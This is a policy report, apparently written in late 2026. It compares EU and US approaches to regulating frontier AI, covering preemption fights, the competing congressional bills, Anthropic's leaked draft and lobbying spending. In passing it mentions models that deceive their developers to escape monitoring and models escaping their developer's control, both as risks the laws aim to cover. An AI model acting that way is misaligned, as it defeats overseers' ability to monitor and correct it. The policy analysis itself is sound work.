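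In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals, including a second omnibus on data and privacy law, with industry papers article by article. They argued that the Commission had adopted key lobbying messages, and called the plans an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Legislators rejected or softened several of the Commission's ideas in the final AI text, so the comparison is better evidence of industry influence on the Commission than on the law.

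### What the delay costs people affected by high-risk systems

Rights groups object mainly to the postponement, and their case is stronger than the dates alone suggest. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system already on the market when the duties start, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. The later start date therefore extends this exemption to systems released during the delay.

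Suppose a company launches software in October 2027 that ranks job applicants. Under the original timetable, it would have had to manage risks, check its training data for bias and provide for human oversight before selling the product. These duties now begin two months after the launch, and the company can keep selling the same design without meeting them, because a single copy sold before the deadline exempts later copies of the same type and model. Someone the software rejects in 2030 could still lack the protection that the Act was supposed to provide from 2026.

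Software makers update their products often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption eventually. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But a private employer could use an unchanged system indefinitely, and companies now have a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid redesigning afterwards. The exemption matters more to workers than most of the Omnibus because the high-risk category includes software that employers use to hire, promote, monitor and dismiss people.

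The Omnibus requires equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights to request a company's AI Act documents from the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the company if necessary. This adds a step, but the market surveillance authority must act without undue delay, and the bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly. The procedure is simpler for companies because they deal with one authority, but an investigation into discrimination now depends on two offices working together.

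Critics won some changes. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but asked for stronger safeguards for fundamental rights, according to Mondaq. The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for systems exempted from the high-risk category. Legislators kept the requirement but removed two items from the form, so the public can still see which companies rely on the exemption. They also added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and extended it to child sexual abuse material.

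### The 2027 review

The EU plans a wider review of its digital rulebook in 2027, which gives companies another chance to ask for what they did not get in the Omnibus. Google's request for a higher threshold and Meta's requests for a pause and a rewritten Code would affect frontier developers most. Of these, only the pause would require new legislation.

The Commission can already change the systemic-risk threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Such an act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Google's higher threshold would therefore need no vote in favour, even though most models above the current threshold would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

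The AI Office can also encourage updates to the Code as the technology changes. According to the third draft, signatories would have to sign any update themselves. A developer could accept a weaker version at once and decline a stricter one. Since the Omnibus, the Commission can no longer respond by giving the stricter version general validity.

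## Replacing state laws with one federal law

In the United States, lobbying to merge AI rules usually means asking Congress to pass one law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. This can save companies work without harming the public, but only if the federal law includes the duties in the state laws it overrides. The first serious proposal in Congress included none of those duties. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier AI law, and the three leading bills would all leave stricter state laws in force.

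### What fifty state laws would cost

A company that sells software nationwide has to read every state's law, track amendments and file with every regulator, so complying with fifty laws costs more than complying with one. This is a problem for makers of hiring or lending software, because states regulate those uses quite differently.

Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws for frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws, which all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The states' proposals were already similar before New York decided to copy California's text. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that the main bills in California, New York and Michigan would all require developers to publish safety protocols covering much the same subjects.

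The staff time needed to comply with state frontier laws is a poor reason to override them. On Rinehart's highest estimate, complying with one such law would take a developer about $416,000 of staff time in the first year. If all fifty states passed one and the developer started from scratch each time, the total would be $20.8 million, which Anthropic takes in in under three hours. If the laws were nearly identical and each additional one added only 5% of the first law's work, the total would be about $1.4 million.

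Conflict between laws is a better reason. If one state required official approval before any release, a developer would find it hard to keep a model out of that state alone, so that state's regulator might in effect decide for the whole country. No state has such a rule, but state laws may soon differ more than they do now. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California unveiled proposals in November 2026 that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies. It is reasonable to think that Congress should decide such matters for the whole country, but that supports a federal rule on shutdowns, not a law that only stops California from writing one.

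### Floor, ceiling or gap

A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed (a floor), set the only permitted rule (a ceiling), or remove the states' rules without replacing them (a gap). For example, New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours and California's is 15 days. A federal floor of seven days would shorten California's deadline but let New York keep its own. A ceiling of seven days would replace both deadlines, and a gap would leave neither state with one.

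| Type of federal law | Deadline in California | Deadline in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Ceiling | 7 days | 7 days |
| Gap: state deadlines overridden, no federal one | None | None |

The floor protects the public in both states at least as well as before, but the company still has two deadlines. The ceiling gives the company a single deadline, which protects Californians better than before and New Yorkers less well. It also stops both states from tightening the rule later, so it matters how long the ceiling lasts and whether a federal agency can update it.

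One law can do all three to different duties, so judging a bill's effect on safety requires checking what Congress would put in place of each state rule.

### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety duties to replace them, so it would have left a gap in frontier developers' obligations.

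The Senate was using a special procedure for budget bills, whose Byrd rule excludes provisions that aren't really about the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around this rule by making broadband grants conditional on states complying with the moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. SB 53 was then still a bill, and Governor Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, so the moratorium could have kept both from ever having any effect.

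Republican leaders tried again late that year, hoping to attach an override to the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States that had those laws could lose some broadband money. He also told White House advisers to draft a federal law for Congress.

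The order did not stop the states from regulating frontier developers. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, SB 53 took effect on 1 January, and Illinois added its own law, SB 315. All three laws were still on the books in October 2026. The order's clearest result in this area was the White House's March 2026 recommendation that Congress override such laws.

The next proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, offered real duties in return for overriding state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released it in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the override would last three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override several state laws on developers, including three for frontier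 developers.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the laws of California and New York. The draft did not require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident, so a developer might have had to report stolen model weights before anyone got hurt, which neither state requires now. But the draft's definition left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which both states include. As a ceiling on state law, the draft would have ended the states' requirement to report such deception.

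The draft also covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A start-up with $30 million in revenue that trains a frontier model has to report incidents in California, but it would have had no federal duties under the draft. If the override had also applied to its state duties, it would have had no duties at either level.

Safety advocates disagreed about how much credit the draft deserved. In a report carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because its override of state laws was so sweeping. He wanted Congress to fix the draft.

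Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names six sponsors, three from each party. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that liked the bill, the July version would have taken precedence over state laws, even stricter ones, on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, but generally left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. It would also have let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model.

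This was a much better trade than the moratorium. States would have lost control over disclosure and reporting, but the public would have gained outside audits and a way to stop a model. California and New York had considered both measures and dropped them.

Senate negotiators were working on their own version, which would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

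### The White House Accord

While Congress was deadlocked, Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

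A task force called the Super Intelligence Force set the auditor deadline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, in October, it commissioned a report on the dangers of AI, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and loss of control. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

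On paper, the Accord's auditor commitment goes further than California or New York law, under which outside checks are optional. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company that hires a lenient auditor risks little more than embarrassment. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies have to choose their auditors before the minimum standards are due.

The Accord doesn't override any state law, and state law could strengthen it. If a company pledged in its SB 53 framework to use its new auditor, California could fine it for failing to do so. A federal law that replaced SB 53 without a similar duty would make the commitment purely voluntary again.

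### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Many safety advocates who had treated the company as an ally were angry. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as suddenly on the defensive.

The draft would require independent evaluators to check developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

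The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

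Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, gives the fullest comparison with the July version of the FRONTIER Act. He makes three main criticisms:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The court would give no deference to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that nothing tells it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
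- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Bullock's objection is strongest against self-certified evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, praised the FRONTIER Act for creating a "competitive market of independent verifiers", in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. He wanted those verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve audits if verifiers are accountable in this way, but otherwise a developer can hire the least demanding one.

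The override largely set a ceiling on what states could require for public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It left state laws on child safety and civil rights alone. It came close to leaving evaluators' qualifications unregulated, because states apparently could not have set standards for them and the Commerce Department could not either. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

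Hashim does say the draft has good provisions on company security and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He described the draft as the company's published policy proposals written as a bill, which a few congressional offices had wanted to see. He said it did not include everything Anthropic wants to become law.

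Cimino accepted some of the criticism of the override and promised to clarify that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. The first change would fill the gap. He also defended having an override at all, saying that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere.

He said the power to block a model was substantial and courts should guard against its abuse, though "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared it to the emergency orders that courts can issue over dangerous workplaces or chemicals. Mowshowitz answers that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He would let the government stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. He points out that the Trump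 administration had already done roughly this to an Anthropic model, without any formal procedure.

Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary decisions after that experience, and court review is a sensible protection against them. But a court can review an order just as well a few days after the government issues it, which would protect the company from lasting abuse without leaving a dangerous model in use before the hearing.

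Cimino defended the damage thresholds by noting that they came from California law, though he thought it was probably time to revisit them. In California, the thresholds determine which risks a developer has to assess and describe, but in Anthropic's draft the same numbers are part of what the government would have to prove before it could stop a model. The word "imminent" makes that even harder to prove.

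On 7 December Dario Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His account is hard to reconcile with Cimino's description of the draft as a translation of company policy, but it fits Amodei's November essay, in which he asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

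### Three bills in early December

By then Congress had stronger options. Trahan had published a new version of the FRONTIER Act in November that sets a federal floor and adds recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks it covers. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, following the outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. The table adds Anthropic's October draft.

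| Proposal | Duties | Power to block a model | State law | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Checks by self-certified evaluators; security protocols | Court order, after proof of a foreseeable and imminent risk | Mostly a ceiling | Anthropic; no known sponsor in Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Checks by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | Floor | Trahan (Democrat); Obernolte still in talks |
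| MONITOR Act | Checks by independent organisations; a licence for each advanced model | No release without approval | Floor | Schiff (Democrat) |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Tests by government evaluators inside the company; government safety standards; liability for harm to third parties | Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency halts | Floor | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats); Maloy (Republican) |

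Suppose tests show that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone planning to try. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer couldn't release the model until the government approved it, so it would stay off the market while officials were unsure. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block the release as unacceptably dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to convince a judge that the harm was imminent, which is hard to do without a known attacker. If the judge was unsure, the model would probably go on sale.

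Licensing has a drawback too, because it would delay safe models as well as unsafe ones. The delay could be long if the regulator had too few staff.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three congressional proposals. Without binding federal standards, a developer could receive a worrying evaluation result without breaking any federal safety rule. Much would depend on whether the regulator was willing to use its blocking power.

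The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require tests before a company used a model internally as well as before release, which matters if the main danger is a model that helps to build its successor. The government's AI testing centre could also make developers keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight. Hashim, who wrote the comparison and favours strong regulation, thinks this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

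He sees timing as the draft's biggest problem. Most of it would not apply for 18 months, although the emergency halts would be available almost at once. If Trump signed it in July 2027, most duties would start in January 2029. The floor makes this delay less harmful, because developers would still have to comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois in the meantime. If Congress instead replaced those laws on the day of signature and started the federal duties 18 months later, it would create a temporary gap.

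### What the November elections changed

The Democrats won both chambers and will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they will choose the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing, so Trahan's and Schiff's bills are much more likely to be considered. However, all three proposals will have to start again, because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress on 3 January 2027.

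The result also makes a ceiling or a gap less likely. Hashim and Irwin reported that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. One possibility was a Senate bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating, but they were far from a deal. The other was the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since replaced.

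Democrats still can't pass a frontier AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so they would need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, which means winning over 11 Republican senators and, in a full House, about 31 Republican representatives.

Winning Republican votes may require overriding state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act limited state law and had three Republican sponsors, while the revised version doesn't limit it and has no Republican sponsors so far. But Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that at least one Republican will accept a federal floor that states can exceed. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, has said that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", so a power to stop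 models may be easier to agree on than how to treat state law.

It is less clear what voters wanted. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said AI and data centres mattered a lot to them. But the question combined the two, and someone worried about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on whether the government should license frontier models.

If the two parties can't agree, the state laws stay in place. Before the election, companies could hope that Congress would replace those laws with fairly mild federal duties. Now a deadlock would leave California free to pursue its shutdown proposals, so developers may have a stronger reason to accept a demanding federal law.

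## How far lobbying caused the changes

AI companies and their investors lobbied hard against the California and New York bills, and both bills ended up weaker. Lobbying probably contributed, especially in New York, where one of the bill's sponsors has described the pressure. The size of the effect is much harder to judge, because California had just passed a milder law that New York could copy. Also, most of the widely reported spending went into the 2026 elections, after both states had settled their texts.

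### What would show cause

A legislator can meet lobbyists, soften a bill afterwards, and have done it for some other reason. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter makes this point about regulatory capture: a rule that suits an industry does not by itself prove capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, apply his warning to AI. Five kinds of evidence would make a stronger case:

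- A company asked for a particular edit and the later text contains it, ideally in the same words.
- The edit followed the request, and nothing else happened in between that could explain it.
- The company had access to the drafters that its opponents lacked.
- Someone who was in the room says the request changed the text.
- The other explanations fit the facts less well.

A 2024 California social media bill offers fairly direct evidence that lobbying changed legislation. The bill, by Assembly member Josh Lowenthal, would have fined social media companies up to $1 million for harming children, and it kept winning unanimous votes. Then Meta, Snap and their trade groups lobbied on it. By the time it left a Senate committee, amendments that closely followed Meta's recommendations had lowered the fines and made violations harder to establish, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new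 tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Lowenthal said the amendments had "completely changed" the bill's intent, and he withdrew it. The evidence that lobbying changed frontier safety laws is less direct.

Capture theory gives a reason to expect industry to win such fights. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) traces the theory to works by Mancur Olson and George Stigler. Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake will organise better than a large public whose members each have little at stake. Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Suppose a weaker duty saves five developers $2 million each and exposes 20 million New Yorkers to expected harm worth $1 each. The public loses twice what the developers gain, but each developer has a good reason to hire a lobbyist, while each resident has little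 reason to write to the governor.

Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to existing law on harm, contracts and crime, because large companies will shape any special rules. One could equally conclude that legislators should negotiate those rules in public. The theory also assumes that the companies' opponents are badly organised, which is only partly true of AI safety advocates.

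### Who spent what

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Its two leaders came from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (AI Safety Newsletter, *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*). Leading the Future finished the 2026 campaign with just over $20 million left (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

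Meta put $65 million into four super PACs, two of which refunded a total of $25 million in July and August 2026, leaving $40 million. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) relays this from the New York Times, along with a report that Brockman had cancelled a further $25 million for Leading the Future. Meta called its refunds "adjustments" and didn't explain them.

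Anthropic's money went mostly to the side that wants stronger safeguards. The company spent $200,000 lobbying over SB 53, which it eventually endorsed, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC network that supports stronger safeguards. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. Across both camps, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and to groups that don't name their donors.

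The sums aimed directly at the RAISE Act were far smaller. Transformer found that by October 2025 the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google advertisements against the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times. One contract included a plan to recruit local people to "champion responsible AI".

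Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates corporations. That figure covers lobbying on all EU technology rules and excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is little guide to what anyone spent lobbying on frontier safety.

### What the election money bought

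AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The table uses figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The two sources sometimes give different totals for the same race.

| Race | Network and candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future against Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
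| Same primary | Public First for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied group for Darline Graham | $4.1–4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz | About $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th | Public First for Scott Singer | About $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint | About $590,000 | Flint conceded |
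| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, in her primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th | Public First against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First for Rhett Marques, in his primary | $960,000 | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts | About $270,000 | Ricketts won |

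Neither side had much success. Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost his June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First supported Bores and outspent Leading the Future in that race by nearly two to one. Olson's theory fits this case badly because the people who wanted regulation also had an organised and well-funded group.

Win rates for these groups are misleading. White describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which AI and cryptocurrency groups give fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. That month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

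Defeating Bores in the June 2026 primary could not have changed his own bill, New York's RAISE Act, because Governor Hochul had made her deal with its sponsors six months earlier. The threat of a campaign against him might have influenced it, however. Wired reported in late November, about a month before the deal, that Leading the Future aimed to stop him.

What happened to Bores may also influence other legislators. Anyone considering a similar bill now knows it could attract $8 million of hostile advertising, and might write a milder one or none at all. This influence would leave almost no evidence. It should weaken if the groups keep losing, because it depends on politicians fearing them.

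### The five tests in New York

NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network publicly asked Hochul for a veto. She signed a weaker law instead, and the groups had not requested her edits in their public letters. Companies may have asked privately for California's text. Such a request would be much better evidence that lobbying caused the changes, but none has become public.

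The timing fits both the lobbying explanation and the simpler explanation that Hochul copied SB 53 equally well. The advertising began in June 2025, as the bill passed, and continued until the December deadline for Hochul's signature. Newsom had signed SB 53 in September.

Hochul negotiated in private, and both sides raised money for her. In October, Bores co-hosted an event that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election, with AI experts and engineers among the guests. She later raised funds in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC. Bores had also given the leading AI companies a draft long before the bill was introduced, and says some responded with "very substantive engagement". He says that the Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest edits and that they then paid for a campaign to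 kill the bill.

Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that during the talks "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community." He said Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups used a "tag-team approach" of hostile publicity. But he doesn't say that this pressure is why Hochul's office insisted on California's approach, and only someone on her side of the talks could confirm that.

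Public opinion doesn't explain the rewrite. Of 79 letters legislators received on the original bill, 73 supported it, and a poll found 84% of New Yorkers in favour. Neither number is decisive, since letter-writers are self-selected and few poll respondents would distinguish the original act from the amended one. Still, Hochul would have had little to fear from voters if she had left the bill alone.

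### Other explanations

The wish for matching laws explains a lot of the New York text, including the nearly identical wording and the narrow rule on stolen model weights. But Hochul didn't insist on a match everywhere, since New York kept its 72-hour deadline and gained a regulator with power to write rules. If her office could accept those differences, it could also have accepted a stricter rule on stolen weights, so matching alone doesn't explain why the stricter rule was dropped.

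Because New York copied language from California's SB 53, its law may also reflect lobbying in California, even if no one lobbied for the same changes in Albany. Scott Wiener's spokesman said discussions with technology companies and others produced the final edits to SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press requested Wiener's correspondence with industry, which might settle whether lobbying shaped those edits. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials refused to release the letters, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

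Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave Wiener a reason to be cautious, with or without lobbyists, and explains why SB 53 started out milder. It could also explain the late cuts, since Wiener still needed Newsom's signature and the governor's office took part in the talks. But lobbying may have helped cause the veto. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, predicted it, arguing that Newsom saw the technology industry as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy. If so, the industry's economic importance may have influenced Newsom without any lobbying.

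Legal limits are a weaker explanation for the changes. NetChoice argued that making companies describe how they reduce risk violated the First Amendment. New York kept that duty and dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, so fear of losing in court on that argument doesn't explain the edits. President Trump's order against state AI laws came eight days before Hochul signed the bill and might have made a milder law look safer, but her office had a template from California well before then.

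Some of the original wording was faulty, such as the vague phrase "unreasonable risk" in the release ban. But the usual way to fix a vague term is to define it, and vagueness is no reason to cut the fines by 90%.

When a decision has several possible causes, lobbying's role can be judged by how much it raised the odds. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Hochul would import California's text without any lobbying, and lobbying raised it to 90%. Then, given that she imported the text, there would be a one-in-three chance that lobbying made the difference. Nobody can measure these odds for a single decision, and someone who starts at 80% would give lobbying much less credit. The evidence so far seems to show that lobbying contributed to her decision, but not that it caused it.

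### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

SOMO makes the bolder claim that lobbying worked in the negotiations over the AI Act. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet senior politicians. France, Germany and Italy then turned against strict binding rules for general-purpose models and argued for self-regulation.

The timing fits, and few campaigners can get a meeting with a head of government. But the testimony is weaker than Gounardes's, because SOMO's main witness, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, campaigns against the companies and didn't attend those meetings, though he followed the process closely. There is also a good alternative explanation, at least for France, which might have wanted to protect its own developer, Mistral, whatever the Americans said. And the three governments didn't get their way,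 since the final act has binding duties for general-purpose models, including those in Article 55.

The later Code of Practice is a better European example of lobbying influence. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the next draft made it one. The change matched the companies' request, unlike the one in New York. Even so, the drafters may have accepted the companies' argument on its merits.

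SOMO also traces the AI Act's reliance on technical standards to an expert group that the Commission set up in 2018. By SOMO's count, 37 of the group's 56 members represented the technology industry. The EU already regulated toys, lifts and medical devices through such standards, so habit may explain the choice better than industry influence does.

### When heavy lobbying failed

In 2024 more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, outnumbering its supporters by over three to one. California's legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature also passed the RAISE Act, which was weakened after it reached the governor. Persuading one governor may be easier than persuading a majority in two chambers. In Congress, where opponents of state AI laws needed legislators' votes, the Senate rejected the moratorium on those laws 99 to 1.

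Lists of supporters are a poor guide to real opinion in either direction. During the EU's debate over the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament voting advice in the name of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses, most didn't remember signing. The council replied to SOMO that it openly discloses its partnership with Google.

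The EU passed the Digital Markets Act and its companion, the Digital Services Act, in 2022 despite a very large lobbying campaign. A Google-funded study had predicted that the new rules would eliminate two million jobs. But the companies won concessions, including exceptions on app stores and the removal of a full ban on advertising that tracks users. More recently, Google and Meta asked for a higher threshold and a pause on the EU's frontier duties and got neither. Lobbyists who fail to stop a law may still have softened it, so looking only at whether laws passed would understate their influence.

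### Research on industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems governments work on, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals at the expense of others. Their answers help identify where to look for influence, but they are opinions and don't show how often any of these channels changed a law.

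Tran and colleagues tested a narrower idea, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. The public can submit comments when a US federal agency writes a rule or gathers views on one. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after removing short, duplicate and unreadable ones. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

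Businesses cited fewer sources than almost everyone else. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a civil society group's cited about nine and a university's nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate businesses did. Companies weren't unusually likely to cite their own research, but 64% of the citations they made to it were to papers that hadn't been peer reviewed. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as individual companies did, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to their associations.

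The results are evidence against this one route to capture, though a company that can lobby officials directly may not bother to cite sources in its comments. The results also don't measure whether comments changed any rule, and earlier research on that question is mixed. Some studies found that business comments influence final rules more than other comments do. An analysis of 854 federal rules found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the times they cited a comment.

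Researchers can do this work because most federal agencies have to publish the comments they receive, but Hochul's negotiations over the RAISE Act produced no such public file.

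## Whether legal duties change what developers do

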